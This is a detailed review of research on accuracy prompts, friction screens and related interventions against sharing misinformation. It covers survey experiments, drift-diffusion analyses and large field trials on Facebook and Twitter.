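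| False posts as a share of the feed | False news | True news | Social posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The prompt combined a reminder about accuracy with a norm message about how many Americans value sharing only accurate content. Participants then rated the accuracy of one false headline. The experiment therefore cannot show the effect of the reminder without the norm message, or of a subtler prompt.

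The researchers expected the combined prompt to work best in the feed with the most false news. Overall, it lowered the odds of sharing a false post by about 30% and left the sharing of true posts unchanged. Its effect on sharing discernment was significant in the two feeds with less false news but not in the 50% feed (p = .062). The differences between the three feeds could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the prompt worked better in the first two. The results are some evidence that prompts still work when false news is scarce. The researchers suggest that seeing many obvious falsehoods may already remind people to think about accuracy, so a prompt would add less.

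As in the feed with coloured borders, the prompt had no detectable effect on liking. Its effect on sharing may also have faded. By the last of the 80 posts in the 12.5% feed, people with the prompt were sharing false posts almost as often as people without it. The decline in the effect was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to test for it well.

Adding social posts to the feed reduced news sharing whether or not people saw the prompt. The odds of sharing a news post, true or false, were about half as high in the 12.5% feed as in the 20% feed. Surveys that show only news probably overstate how much of it people share.

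### Entertainment and harmless fakes

Much of what people share is meant to amuse. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested accuracy prompts on 1,003 people using 16 entertainment headlines. A true one reported the theft of a solid gold toilet, and a false one reported the discovery of rat-sized fossil elephants. Some participants were prompted by first rating the accuracy of other headlines, and others by saying whether it is important to share only accurate content.

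Neither prompt detectably improved sharing discernment. On the 0–100 scale, the gain from rating headlines was about 1 point, with an interval from −3 to 5, and the gain from the importance question was no larger. The pooled average of 3.8 points lies within that interval, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of typical size.

The control group was as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Participants could also have used the source shown with each headline to help judge its accuracy, since they rated the sources of the true headlines as far more trustworthy than those of the false ones. Perhaps they did not mind whether an amusing story was true, in which case thinking about accuracy would hardly affect whether they shared it.

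*Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024) reports a similar pattern among 525 people. An accuracy prompt made them less likely to share a false news headline, both publicly and privately, but had no detectable effect on whether they shared a harmless deepfake, a video fabricated with AI. This also fits the idea that people care less about truth when a falsehood seems harmless. However, the researchers tested the headline and the video separately, so the results do not establish that the two effects differ.

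### From a survey average to a real feed

The results from other settings in this table suggest how far off a platform could be if it used the pooled average to predict a prompt's effect on its own users. Points are steps on the 0–100 scale or percentages of posts, depending on the experiment, and percentages in brackets are relative reductions.

| Setting | Fall in false sharing | Gain in sharing discernment |
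|---|---|---|
| Pooled American surveys | 3.4 points (10%) | 3.8 points |
| 16 countries, as reanalysed by Plank | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 2.3 points (4.9%) | Not comparable |
| Scrollable feed, prompt without borders | (8.8%) | 1.7 points |
| Entertainment headlines, rating prompt | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |

The pooled gain, an average across 20 experiments, has a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 4.8 points. But results differed a good deal between experiments. The variation that Pennycook and Rand report implies that the true effect in another experiment of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points. A real feed differs from those experiments more than they differ from one another, so the effect there is even less certain.

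Effects measured in percentage points also transfer poorly to places where people share little. A user who shares 2 of every 100 false posts cannot share 3.4 fewer. Measuring the relative reduction avoids this problem. That reduction was fairly similar in the scrollable feed but only half as large in Kenya and Nigeria.

Inattention could shrink the effect further. If the prompt raises discernment by 3.9 points for attentive people and 0.7 for inattentive ones, the average gain is 2.8 points when two-thirds of a group are attentive, but 1.8 when only a third of the people scrolling through a feed are.

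The mix of true and false news in a feed matters most if a prompt also discourages people from sharing true stories. In Plank's reanalysis, willingness to share fell by 3.8 points for false headlines and 1.4 for true ones. If each point meant one fewer share per 100 posts seen, 100 people who each saw 10 false stories and 10 true ones would share 38 fewer false stories and 14 fewer true ones. If each person saw 40 true stories instead of 10, the group would share 56 fewer true stories and still 38 fewer false ones.

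## Whether accuracy prompts work by slowing people down

An accuracy prompt might make people think longer about each headline, or they might spend the same amount of time but think about whether the headline is true. A delay alone could replace the prompt only if the extra time is what helps.

Sharing discernment rises in both cases, so researchers need response times, not just average ratings, to distinguish them. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to analyse choices and response times together. The model treats a choice as evidence building up until it reaches one of two limits.

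### The drift-diffusion model

Someone deciding whether to share a headline gathers evidence for and against sharing it. "Evidence" here means anything that sways the decision, even if it has nothing to do with truth, such as a respectable-looking source, a claim that sounds far-fetched, or the thought that a friend would find it funny. This evidence varies from moment to moment, so the running total rises and falls, and the person decides when it reaches the limit for "share" or the limit for "don't share".

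*The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) describes four core components of the diffusion model. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards one limit. It is high when the evidence is clear and the person gives it weight. When it is near zero, choices are slow and little better than chance. The distance between the limits, a, measures caution, or how much evidence the person needs before deciding. The starting point reflects any initial leaning. Non-decision time is the time spent on things like taking in the text and pressing a button, which lengthen the response without affecting the choice.

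For sharing, researchers can treat one limit as the "correct" choice, meaning that the person shares a true headline or passes over a false one. If the person starts midway between the limits and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give equivalent equations, with non-decision time added to the second.

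| Hypothetical person | Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 3 | 82% | 1.91 seconds |
| Gives truth more weight | 0.75 | 2 | 82% | 0.85 seconds |

Both people make the same gain in correct choices, but the cautious person takes twice as long to decide, while the person who gives truth more weight decides slightly faster than before.

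The difference in time is even larger when people start with little discernment, as they do in most sharing surveys. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, sharing discernment (H − F) equals 2 × P(correct) − 1, or tanh(va/2). For small values this is close to va/2, so discernment grows in proportion to caution, while decision time grows with the square of caution. When the drift rate is zero, decision time averages a²/4. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) states this result for limits at +a and −a, where the average is a².

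In the 20 pooled American experiments, prompts raised sharing discernment from 5.3 points to 9.1. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that these were percentages of headlines shared and that *a* was 2 without a prompt. If caution produced the whole gain, people would spend about three seconds deciding instead of one, not counting reading time. If a higher drift rate produced it, they would still take about one second.

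### What prompts change

In *Thinking more or thinking differently*, Lin, Pennycook and Rand (2023) used the model to find out which of these happens. In *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, Lin, Bear and colleagues summarise this analysis of 5,633 people in six sharing experiments with the single-headline prompt.

The prompt increased the drift rate, which in this analysis measures how strongly a headline's truth influences the decision, but did not detectably change the distance between the limits. Prompted participants therefore seem to have deliberated about as much as the others but given more weight to whether a headline was true. This fits the inattention account and goes against the common idea that a prompt switches people from quick intuition to slow reflection.

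The analysis of thousands of people found no change in caution, but it could have missed a small one. If caution explained the whole gain, decision times would have changed so much that the analysis would probably have detected it. The result may not apply to longer tasks, such as explaining how one knows that a headline is true.

A higher drift rate also doesn't explain why people gave truth more weight. It would rise in the same way whether they remembered to consider accuracy or felt embarrassed to share something they knew was false.

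Lin, Bear and colleagues also applied the model to 7,066 people in 16 countries who judged whether headlines were accurate. In a preliminary analysis of 5% of the data, people had higher drift rates if they did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, enjoyed thinking or had more education. More attentive people were more cautious. Because these are correlations, they do not show that making people more cautious would make them better judges.

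The model may also explain why time limits harm judgements of truth even though prompts seem to work without adding time. Whether a headline is true has a fairly strong effect on whether people judge it accurate, but only a weak effect on whether they share it, so extra time helps more with judging. In the COVID-19 surveys of 2020, the gap between true and false headlines was 27 points for judging and 6 for sharing. According to the formulas, if people became 50% more cautious, the gap would widen to 39 points for judging and only 9 for sharing, and decisions would take a little over twice as long in both cases.

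These calculations assume that people use the extra time to gather more evidence. If a platform greys out its share button for three seconds and users just wait, the delay adds to non-decision time but doesn't affect what they choose.

All these conclusions depend on how closely the task matches the model's assumptions, a requirement for valid inference that Boag and colleagues (2025) stress in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*. Psychologists often use the model for quick, simple choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. A headline takes several seconds to read, and people form opinions as they read it, so reading and deciding are hard to separate.

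Even with simple stimuli, the parameters may not isolate the separate processes they are named after. Rafiei and Rahnev had 20 people make 5,000 perceptual judgements each, under five levels of emphasis on speed or accuracy. A model in which this emphasis changed only the distance between the limits could not reproduce the pattern of response times. "Caution" in the sharing studies may therefore be an imperfect measure of how much people deliberate.

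### Prompts compared with labels, tips and norms

*Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing* (Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy prompts with warning labels, media literacy tips and social norm cues. It used the drift-diffusion model to examine how each one worked.

Labels and tips substantially improved the quality of what people shared. Norm cues had a more modest effect, and accuracy prompts helped only slightly. *A Unified Framework for Understanding and Intervening on False News Sharing*, an earlier version of the paper, also ranked accuracy prompts last.

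Labels shifted people's initial leaning towards sharing better news. This makes sense if readers notice a label before they have taken in the headline. In the model, when the evidence favours neither option, the chance of sharing equals how far the starting point is along the line from "don't share" to "share". If a label on a false story moves that point from 50% to 35% of the way, the chance of sharing also falls from 50% to 35%. The decision becomes slightly quicker too, so a label can have a large effect without slowing anyone down.

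Tips worked later in the decision. They improved how people processed the content of the news and made them more cautious before choosing. This is the best evidence from these models that an intervention can work partly by making people deliberate more. But tips also tell people what to look for, such as an odd web address, so the extra caution might not have helped without the advice.

The interventions in the ranking are not directly comparable. A label gives people information about a particular story, but someone has to check that story first, which a prompt does not require.

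The evidence that tips work better than prompts is weaker than the evidence that labels do. Tips had a smaller effect than the single-headline prompt in the 16-country experiment and about the same effect in the American COVID-19 surveys. The wording of the tips or the choice of headlines could explain the difference.

Gollwitzer and colleagues found that the effects held across people of different ages, politics and levels of social media use, and for both believable and unbelievable headlines. Earlier prompts had mostly reduced the sharing of headlines that people found implausible. But the effect of the prompts here was so subtle that it would be difficult to tell whether it was larger for some headlines than for others.

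### When more caution would help

One analysis gives more support to the advice to slow down. In *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*, Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) applied the model to an earlier survey by Pennycook and Rand with 12 misleading and 12 reliable headlines. Participants had said whether they would share each headline by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers counted "maybe" as "yes".

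People initially leaned slightly towards sharing, and more so for misleading headlines. The evidence they then gathered pushed them towards not sharing, again more strongly for misleading headlines. Decisions not to share also tended to take longer. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues conclude that people are instinctively inclined to share misleading news, and that further thought curbs this inclination.

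If this is right, greater caution could improve sharing discernment, because it gives the later evidence more time to overcome the first impulse. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the starting point is a percentage of the distance from "don't share" to "share" and a negative drift leads away from sharing:

| Headline | Starting point | Drift rate | Chance of sharing, a = 2 | Chance of sharing, a = 3 |
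|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 60% | −0.3 | 45% | 39% |
| True | 55% | −0.1 | 50% | 48% |

The extra caution lowers sharing of both headlines, but it lowers sharing of the false one more, so the gap grows from 5 points to 9.

The survey did not slow anyone down, so the idea remains a prediction. The difference in starting points is also odd, because people cannot know whether a headline is misleading before they read it, and so have no reason to start out leaning further towards sharing misleading ones. The estimate probably reflects a very quick reaction to the picture or the wording, which appears in the model as a leaning that was there from the start.

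### Habit

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argued in 2023 that much sharing of misinformation is habitual. In their view, frequent users have shared so often that a familiar cue on the screen leads them to share again without considering the consequences. A reminder to consider accuracy should do little for these users, even if they care about it and can recognise the falsehood, because they share without thinking about what they know. An interruption at the share button has a better chance of working because it comes between the cue and the sharing.

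The same researchers tested the first prediction on 839 people from Mechanical Turk, who saw eight true and eight false headlines. Half of them rated the accuracy of all 16 before saying which they would share, and the other half answered the sharing questions first. Participants also reported the extent to which they shared news on Facebook automatically or without thinking. The researchers concluded that considering accuracy reduced the spread of misinformation, "but not among the most habitual users".

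Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, a 2025 re-examination of this experiment, found that the data do not support that conclusion. People with strong habits were less discerning overall, but rating accuracy first improved discernment on average, and the improvement did not detectably depend on habit. The average gain was 0.40 on the statistical model's log-odds scale, and it changed by an estimated 0.03 for each extra unit of habit.

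That estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the experiment also does not show that prompts work equally well for everyone. The gain could disappear or more than double across three units of habit. Clearer Thinking also found that one of the four habit questions asked about reading news instead of sharing it, that nobody had screened out careless participants, and that the main statistical model had not reached a stable solution. The original researchers dispute how serious many of these problems are.

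The question matters because habitual sharers may spread much of the false news. The original researchers reported that the 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 39% of the misinformation shared in this experiment, but Clearer Thinking could not reproduce many of the paper's numbers. The fast sharing that Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues found is consistent with habit, but people may also share a story quickly because they find it obviously funny.

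### Social rewards

Another explanation is that people share whatever gets approval, and false stories get as much of it as true ones. A reminder about accuracy doesn't change those rewards, so it should have little effect, or one that fades as likes come in. Most surveys that test accuracy prompts cannot check this explanation because nobody reacts to what participants say they would share.

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig and colleagues (2023) changed the rewards instead. In a first experiment, 106 Americans used "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" buttons to react to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true. They distinguished true posts from false ones much better with the trust and distrust buttons than with the like and dislike buttons. New participants then chose which posts to share on a simulated platform and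 saw how many people had reacted. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment.

In the second experiment, which had 288 participants, each person saw only one kind of reaction or none. In the third, which had 391 participants, each person saw likes and dislikes together, trusts and distrusts together, or no reactions. The last column below is calculated from the published averages for total sharing and discernment.

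| Experiment and feedback | Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) | Sharing discernment | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second: none | 0.098 | 2.15 | 8.4 points | 24% |
| Second: likes or dislikes | 0.100 | 2.37 | 8.5 | 30% |
| Second: trusts or distrusts | 0.216 | 2.40 | 18.0 | 23% |
| Third: none | 0.006 | 2.24 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Third: likes and dislikes | 0.037 | 2.21 | 4.2 | 28% |
| Third: trusts and distrusts | 0.120 | 2.21 | 10.1 | 31% |

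In both experiments, trust feedback more than doubled sharing discernment (how much more people share true news than false) compared with likes and dislikes. It increased the drift rate (how quickly evidence builds up) towards choices that favour truth, but caution did not differ. Further experiments replicated these results.

In the second experiment, people who received likes or dislikes were more cautious than people who received no feedback, but no more discerning. The drift rate was so low that, according to the formulas, this much extra caution would add only about one point. In the third experiment, the group with likes and dislikes would have to take about 7.5 seconds per decision on average, instead of 1.2, to match the trust group through caution alone.

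These times exclude about seven seconds per post of non-decision time in the model. Participants probably spent much of that time reading, and they must have begun to make up their minds as they read. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the times themselves.

Whether trust feedback reduced the spread of misinformation, as Globig and colleagues report, depends on the comparison (last column). In the second experiment, people who received trust feedback shared fewer false posts than people who received likes or dislikes, but about as many as people who received no feedback. In the third, they shared more false posts than either other group. They shared more true posts too, and discernment improved because that increase was larger.

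The experiments show that rewards can make truth matter more in a decision, but they did not include an accuracy prompt, so they do not show whether rewards work better than prompts. They also suggest that a higher drift rate can have several causes. An accuracy prompt raised it in Lin, Pennycook and Rand's analysis, and the prospect of other people's distrust raised it in these experiments.

Trust feedback may also have made participants' beliefs more accurate. At the end of the second experiment, their accuracy ratings were off by an average of 47.2 points out of 100 with trust feedback and 50.6 with likes or dislikes. There was no such difference in the third experiment, but there was in two replications. Since participants had seen how many people trusted or distrusted the posts they shared, they may just have learned which posts others doubted.

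### Partisan motives

People may also share false news because it helps their side. If they knowingly put party ahead of truth, an accuracy prompt should not change how they share stories that suit them. But prompts did help Republicans in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, though the reanalysis by Pit suggests that prompts don't make people less drawn to headlines that favor their side. Prompts therefore seem able to strengthen people's concern for truth without removing their partisan motives.

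The worry that extra thought serves party loyalty can also arise in the drift-diffusion model, where caution makes people more likely to choose whatever the evidence already favours. If the drift rate towards the correct choice is −0.5, raising the caution parameter a from 2 to 3 lowers the proportion of correct choices from 27% to 18%. A partisan who dwells on how damaging a false story is to the other side would therefore become more likely to share it.

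People gather evidence unevenly when they want a particular answer. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether they were in a desirable state, which brought more rewards than losses, or an undesirable one. They could not change their state, and they earned most by judging correctly. Even so, they needed a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to conclude that they were in the desirable state, and they stopped gathering evidence sooner when they reached that conclusion.

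*Thinking in Vain* examined whether extra thought corrects a different kind of bias, using problems where a stereotype can conflict with a base rate, meaning how common each type of person is. Its model predicts that when people weigh evidence in a biased way, thinking longer brings sharply diminishing gains in accuracy. Consistent with this, pooled data from 2,428 people showed that thinking longer did not substantially help the most biased participants correct their errors. The problems did not involve news or political party, but pausing before sharing has the same limitation if people spend the pause on the considerations that misled them.

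## Trials and design changes on Facebook and Twitter

Survey participants know that researchers are watching, and they report what they would share without actually sharing it. Field trials record what people post on a platform, usually without their knowing that they are in a study. However, researchers have less control in these trials. They often cannot tell whether a user noticed a prompt, and they need a way to decide which of millions of posts are false.

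### Private messages on Twitter

In the 2021 paper that reported their first survey experiments, Pennycook and colleagues also tested the single-headline prompt on 5,379 Twitter users. All had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning American sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy.

Twitter let an account send private messages only to its own followers, so the researchers created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and used them to follow people who had retweeted those links. About 8% followed back. Those who met the study's criteria later received a message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a non-political headline was. The researchers hoped that reading the first line would be enough to make people think about accuracy, and did not expect replies.

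The researchers chose the date of each person's message at random. On any given day, they could then compare people who had just received it with people still waiting for it, over the next 24 hours.

The researchers measured the quality of shared links using fact-checkers' ratings of 60 news sites, from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. Before the message, the links these users posted averaged 0.34. The message raised that average by 4.8%, counting only days on which users would have posted a link to a rated site, or by 2.1% counting every day. The larger figure is a rise of about 0.016, roughly the effect of 2 in every 100 links going to the *New York Times* instead of Breitbart.

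Sharing discernment was 2.8 times as high after the message. Discernment here means links to mainstream sites minus links to fake or highly partisan ones, per person per day. As in the surveys, the ratio is large because discernment started low. The estimates imply that it rose from roughly 0.03 links a day to 0.09.

The message improved the quality of plain retweets, which made up 72% of the posts, but had no detectable effect on posts in which people wrote something of their own. This fits the inattention account, since people probably think more about a story when they write a comment on it. But people who comment may also hold stronger views, which would make them harder to influence.

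The statistical evidence is weaker than in the survey experiments. The researchers sent the messages in three waves and preregistered plans for the second and third, but later realised that none of their planned analyses was valid. They had planned to leave out days on which a person posted no links to rated sites, but the message might change whether people posted at all, so the people left in the two groups might no longer be comparable. They instead ran 192 other analyses, 82% of which showed a significant improvement. The result therefore doesn't depend on one analytical choice, but all 192 analyses use the same tweets, so they cannot rule out that the improvement arose by chance.

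Twitter blocked some of the accounts sending the messages partway through, and on one day only 184 of 369 planned messages went out. The participants were unusual because they had followed back an account they didn't know. They were older, more conservative and more likely to be bots than users who had not followed back.

### A trial on 33 million Facebook users

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts shown as advertisements, a more realistic method for a platform than reminders from a fake cooking account. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, ran one trial on Facebook, and academics ran another on Twitter. Pennycook and Rand co-led the paper. It came out as a preprint in February 2024, and one co-author's university page still listed it without a journal in August 2026.

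The Facebook trial ran from 19 January to 10 February 2023 and covered 33,043,471 American users. About 350,000 of them were included because they had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw accuracy prompts in place of some of their usual advertisements, an average of 3.2 times over the three weeks. The rest saw ordinary advertisements. The prompts had three versions: images with tips for thinking critically before sharing, a nine-second video that urged people to check for accuracy, and a mixture that included a poll question and a message about social norms.

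Meta counted a post as misinformation if outside fact-checkers or a representative panel of Facebook users had flagged it, or if Facebook's software predicted that it was misinformation. This method classifies each post separately, including posts that don't link to a news site. But the software sometimes flags true posts by mistake, and a prompt would probably not stop people from sharing those. Such errors would make the relative reduction look smaller than it was.

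The main outcome was whether a person shared any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt or, in the control group, in the hour after a prompt would have appeared. Lin, Garro and colleagues give the changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. One basis point is 100 people in a million, so their estimate of 0.38 basis points for all users means 38 fewer sharers per million people prompted, and their estimate of 5.70 for recent sharers means 570 fewer.

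| Facebook users | Sharers per million without a prompt | Change with a prompt (95% interval) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,125 | −38 (−69 to −7) | −1.8% |
| Shared misinformation in the week before | 21,900 | −570 (−962 to −178) | −2.6% |
| Did not share any in the week before | 765 | −2 (−22 to +18) | −0.3% |

About 16.5 million people were in the group that received prompts. In the hour after the first prompt, 34,456 of them shared misinformation, about 620 fewer than expected from the control group's rate. Nearly all of that difference came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, because the others shared little of it anyway.

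It is unclear whether prompts work on the most persistent sharers. Among the repeat offenders Meta added to the trial, 7.31% of recent sharers in the control group shared misinformation in that hour, compared with 7.21% of those with prompts, a relative reduction of 1.4%. With about 131,000 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with the average reduction of 2.6%.

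Among people who had recently shared misinformation, the tips reduced the number who did so again by 1.0%, and the other two versions each reduced it by 3.4%. The difference between the tips and the other versions could be due to chance.

#### Whether people shared less of everything

Among recent sharers, the number of misinformation posts fell by 2.9%. The number of other posts fell by an estimated 0.6%, with an interval from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 0.3%, so that drop could be chance. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, so general caution about sharing does not seem to explain the whole effect. But people share many more ordinary posts than false ones, so even a 0.6% fall could mean losing more ordinary posts than misinformation.

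#### Three weeks later

Lin, Garro and colleagues found no detectable effect of the prompts on whether users shared misinformation over the full three weeks. In the control group, 13.4% of users did so at least once. The estimate for the prompt group was 120 fewer people per million, but the interval runs from 360 fewer to 120 more.

This is consistent with the result for the first hour. If each of the 3.2 prompts stopped 38 people per million from sharing false posts for an hour and then wore off, together they would stop at most about 120 people per million from sharing any during the three weeks, and fewer if some of those people shared another false post on a different day. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from chance even with 33 million users.

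The trial provides good evidence against a lasting effect. Misinformation posts fell by 2.0% in the first hour across all users, but by only 0.15% over the three weeks, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.6%. A prompt every week or so therefore barely reduces the total, even if each one works briefly.

After the campaign, Meta also asked some users whether they had thought about the accuracy of Facebook posts in the last 14 days. In the control groups, 38% to 48% said yes, and the figure was 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher in the groups with prompts. This supports the idea that the advertisements brought accuracy to mind, but only about 2% of users answer such surveys, and some may have said yes because they remembered the advertisement.

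### Several prompts a day on Twitter

If the effect of a prompt fades within hours, showing prompts every day might sustain it. The academic team tested this in a set of experiments on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022. They made 50 different short, silent videos, each mentioning accuracy, so that people would not tire of one message. Users who received them as advertisements saw about three a day for 8 to 22 days.

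The main result comes from three experiments with 75,763 users who had recently shared questionable material. Users in the first had linked to low-quality news sites, those in the second had tweeted about the "deep state", a supposed secret government within the government, and those in the third had used hashtags linked to the 2022 truckers' protest in Canada against COVID-19 vaccination rules.

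The researchers could not check every tweet, so in the two mostly American experiments they judged links by their source. They used quality scores from 0 to 1 for 11,520 sites and counted plain retweets that linked to sites scoring 0.70 or less. This measure is much rougher than Meta's because low-quality sites can publish true stories and good sites can make mistakes.

The main outcome in the Canadian experiment was the number of protest hashtags that people retweeted. The team had preregistered it, but it is an odd measure of misinformation. The hashtags that qualified people for the experiment included #freedomconvoy and #trudeauresign, which express political opinions. Someone who stops using such a slogan may have become less willing to argue about politics without becoming more careful about facts.

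| Twitter users | Change in low-quality sharing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three experiments, everyone assigned to prompts | −3.7% | −6.0% to −1.3% |
| The same experiments, only people who saw at least one prompt | −6.3% | −10.1% to −2.3% |
| The same experiments, low-quality links in place of hashtags | −2.4% | −4.4% to −0.3% |
| Fourth experiment, less active users | +1.6% | −0.6% to +3.9% |
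| All four experiments combined | −0.8% | −2.5% to +0.8% |

The 3.7% figure is the reduction in low-quality retweets among everyone assigned to receive prompts, and 6.3% is the estimated reduction among the roughly 60% who saw at least one. The researchers did not know which users had seen a prompt, so they divided the overall effect by the proportion reached. That is reasonable if the people reached shared about as much as the others. But people who spend more time on Twitter have more chances to see an advertisement, and they probably also retweet more. If the people reached made 80% of the low-quality retweets, the reduction among them would be about 4.6%.

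These results are based on counts of posts, although the preprint's summary describes them as a fall in the probability of sharing low-quality content. A fall of 3.7% means that a group that would have shared 1,000 low-quality posts shared 963. The Facebook trial instead measured how many people stopped sharing altogether, so the two sets of percentages are only roughly comparable.

The fourth experiment used the same advertisements on 81,290 people who had shared links to low-quality sites, but not in the previous three weeks. It found no effect, and the four experiments combined show no detectable effect. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) reports over 157,000 users and a reduction of up to 6.3% for the Twitter study. The user count includes the fourth experiment, but the 6.3% comes only from the other three.

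It makes sense to treat the fourth group separately because people who share little misinformation have little to cut back on, and the Facebook trial found the same pattern. But the researchers decided how to combine the experiments only after collecting all the data. They had not preregistered the first experiment, and they submitted the plans for the third and fourth after collecting the data but before analysing it. The claim that prompts work on recent sharers is plausible, and results from both platforms support it, but it would be stronger if the researchers had planned in advance to separate the groups this way.

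Prompted users in the three main experiments retweeted about as many other posts as the control group, with an estimated fall of 0.4%. The prompts' effect did not weaken over the days of the campaign or differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. However, the prompts did not detectably change the proportion of a person's retweets that linked to low-quality sites. The researchers had preregistered this outcome as a test of whether prompts specifically reduce low-quality sharing, but later decided that directly comparing low-quality retweets with other retweets was a better test. In that comparison, the prompts reduced low-quality retweets more than other retweets, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .040).

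#### Why the effects are smaller than in surveys

These reductions of about 2% to 6% are smaller than the 10% found in the pooled American surveys. In a survey, everyone sees the prompt, the false headlines are definitely false, and people respond to them within minutes. On a platform, many people scroll past an advertisement without reading it, and errors in identifying misinformation make the measured effect smaller.

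The groups can also affect each other. If a prompted user decides not to share a false story, friends in the control group may never see it and so cannot share it. This lowers misinformation sharing in both groups and makes the measured difference between them smaller than the prompt's true effect.

Lin, Garro and colleagues argue that the effects are in line with those of other online advertising. In one set of over 600 advertising experiments on Facebook, the median campaign raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) also tried to use advertisements to improve what people share. They targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either an inoculation video about emotional manipulation or a control video. They predicted that people who saw the inoculation video would share less from unreliable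 sources, but reported null results. The video did not remind people about accuracy, so this is not a failed replication of the prompt trials, but it does show that a large advertising campaign can have no measurable effect on what people share.

### Facebook's confirmation screen

None of these trials delayed anyone. The best evidence on friction from Facebook is an experiment by its own staff. In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (2022), Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues tested a screen that appeared when people pressed "Share" on a link that mentioned COVID-19. People could press "Continue" to reach the usual window for writing a post, or cancel by pressing "Go back" or clicking outside the screen.

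The screen appeared on both true and false links because the software that triggered it checked only for mentions of COVID-19. Besides slowing people down, the screen displayed a notice that the post mentioned COVID-19, directed them to Facebook's information page on the disease, and gave basic facts about the website behind the link. The experiment compared the screen with all these features to no screen, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from slowing people down.

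People cancelled 45.8% of shares at this screen: 4.5% by pressing "Go back" and 41.3% by clicking outside the screen. Pressing "Go back" is a fairly clear sign that someone changed their mind. Clicking outside the screen could mean the same, but people also dismiss pop-ups by reflex, and some may then have pressed "Share" again.

Even the total of 45.8% is not the proportion of shares that the screen prevented, because people who did not see the screen could also abandon a post in the writing window. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues do not report how many did. In the experiment by Guriev and colleagues, most people in the control group who chose a tweet to share never finished posting it, although nobody had tried to discourage them.

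People also grew used to the screen. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the proportion of shares cancelled fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth. It levelled off at around the fifth viewing, and people still cancelled some shares after that. This group was probably keener to share than most, since they had to keep trying to share links about COVID-19 to see the screen ten times.

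A better test of the screen is how much misinformation people saw, because the researchers measured this in both groups:

| Links | Change in all views | Change in views of confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health | −1.53% | −12.90% |

"Confirmed" here means that outside fact-checkers had marked the posts as misinformation. Views of these posts fell much more than views overall, which suggests that the screen did not reduce all views by the same proportion. All four changes were statistically significant, but the researchers did not publish confidence intervals, the number of people in the experiment, or the number of views that the percentages refer to. Without that last number, readers can't convert 5.25% into views per million.

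It is also unclear how the screen produced this fall. The researchers compared what users with and without the screen saw in their own feeds. A person who cancels a share spares their friends from the post, but has already seen it. Facebook's ranking software may have responded to the cancelled shares by showing these users fewer posts of the same kind. If so, the 5.25% leaves out most of the benefit to the people who would have seen the shared posts, as Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues point out.

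### Twitter's changed retweet button

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button for a similar purpose. People who pressed it now saw a prompt to write a "quote tweet", a retweet with a comment added. Twitter hoped that this would make people think about what they were sharing. The change was closer to plain friction than Facebook's screen was, because it gave no information about the post.

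Economists Ershov and Morales studied the effect of Twitter's design change in *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average. Some people may have written a quote tweet instead, so the total fall in sharing could be smaller. But visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, which suggests that fewer people saw the news.

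The change did not improve the mix of news that people shared. Ershov and Morales compared outlets that independent raters considered factual with outlets the raters considered unreliable. Retweets of the unreliable outlets fell no more than retweets of the factual ones, and possibly less.

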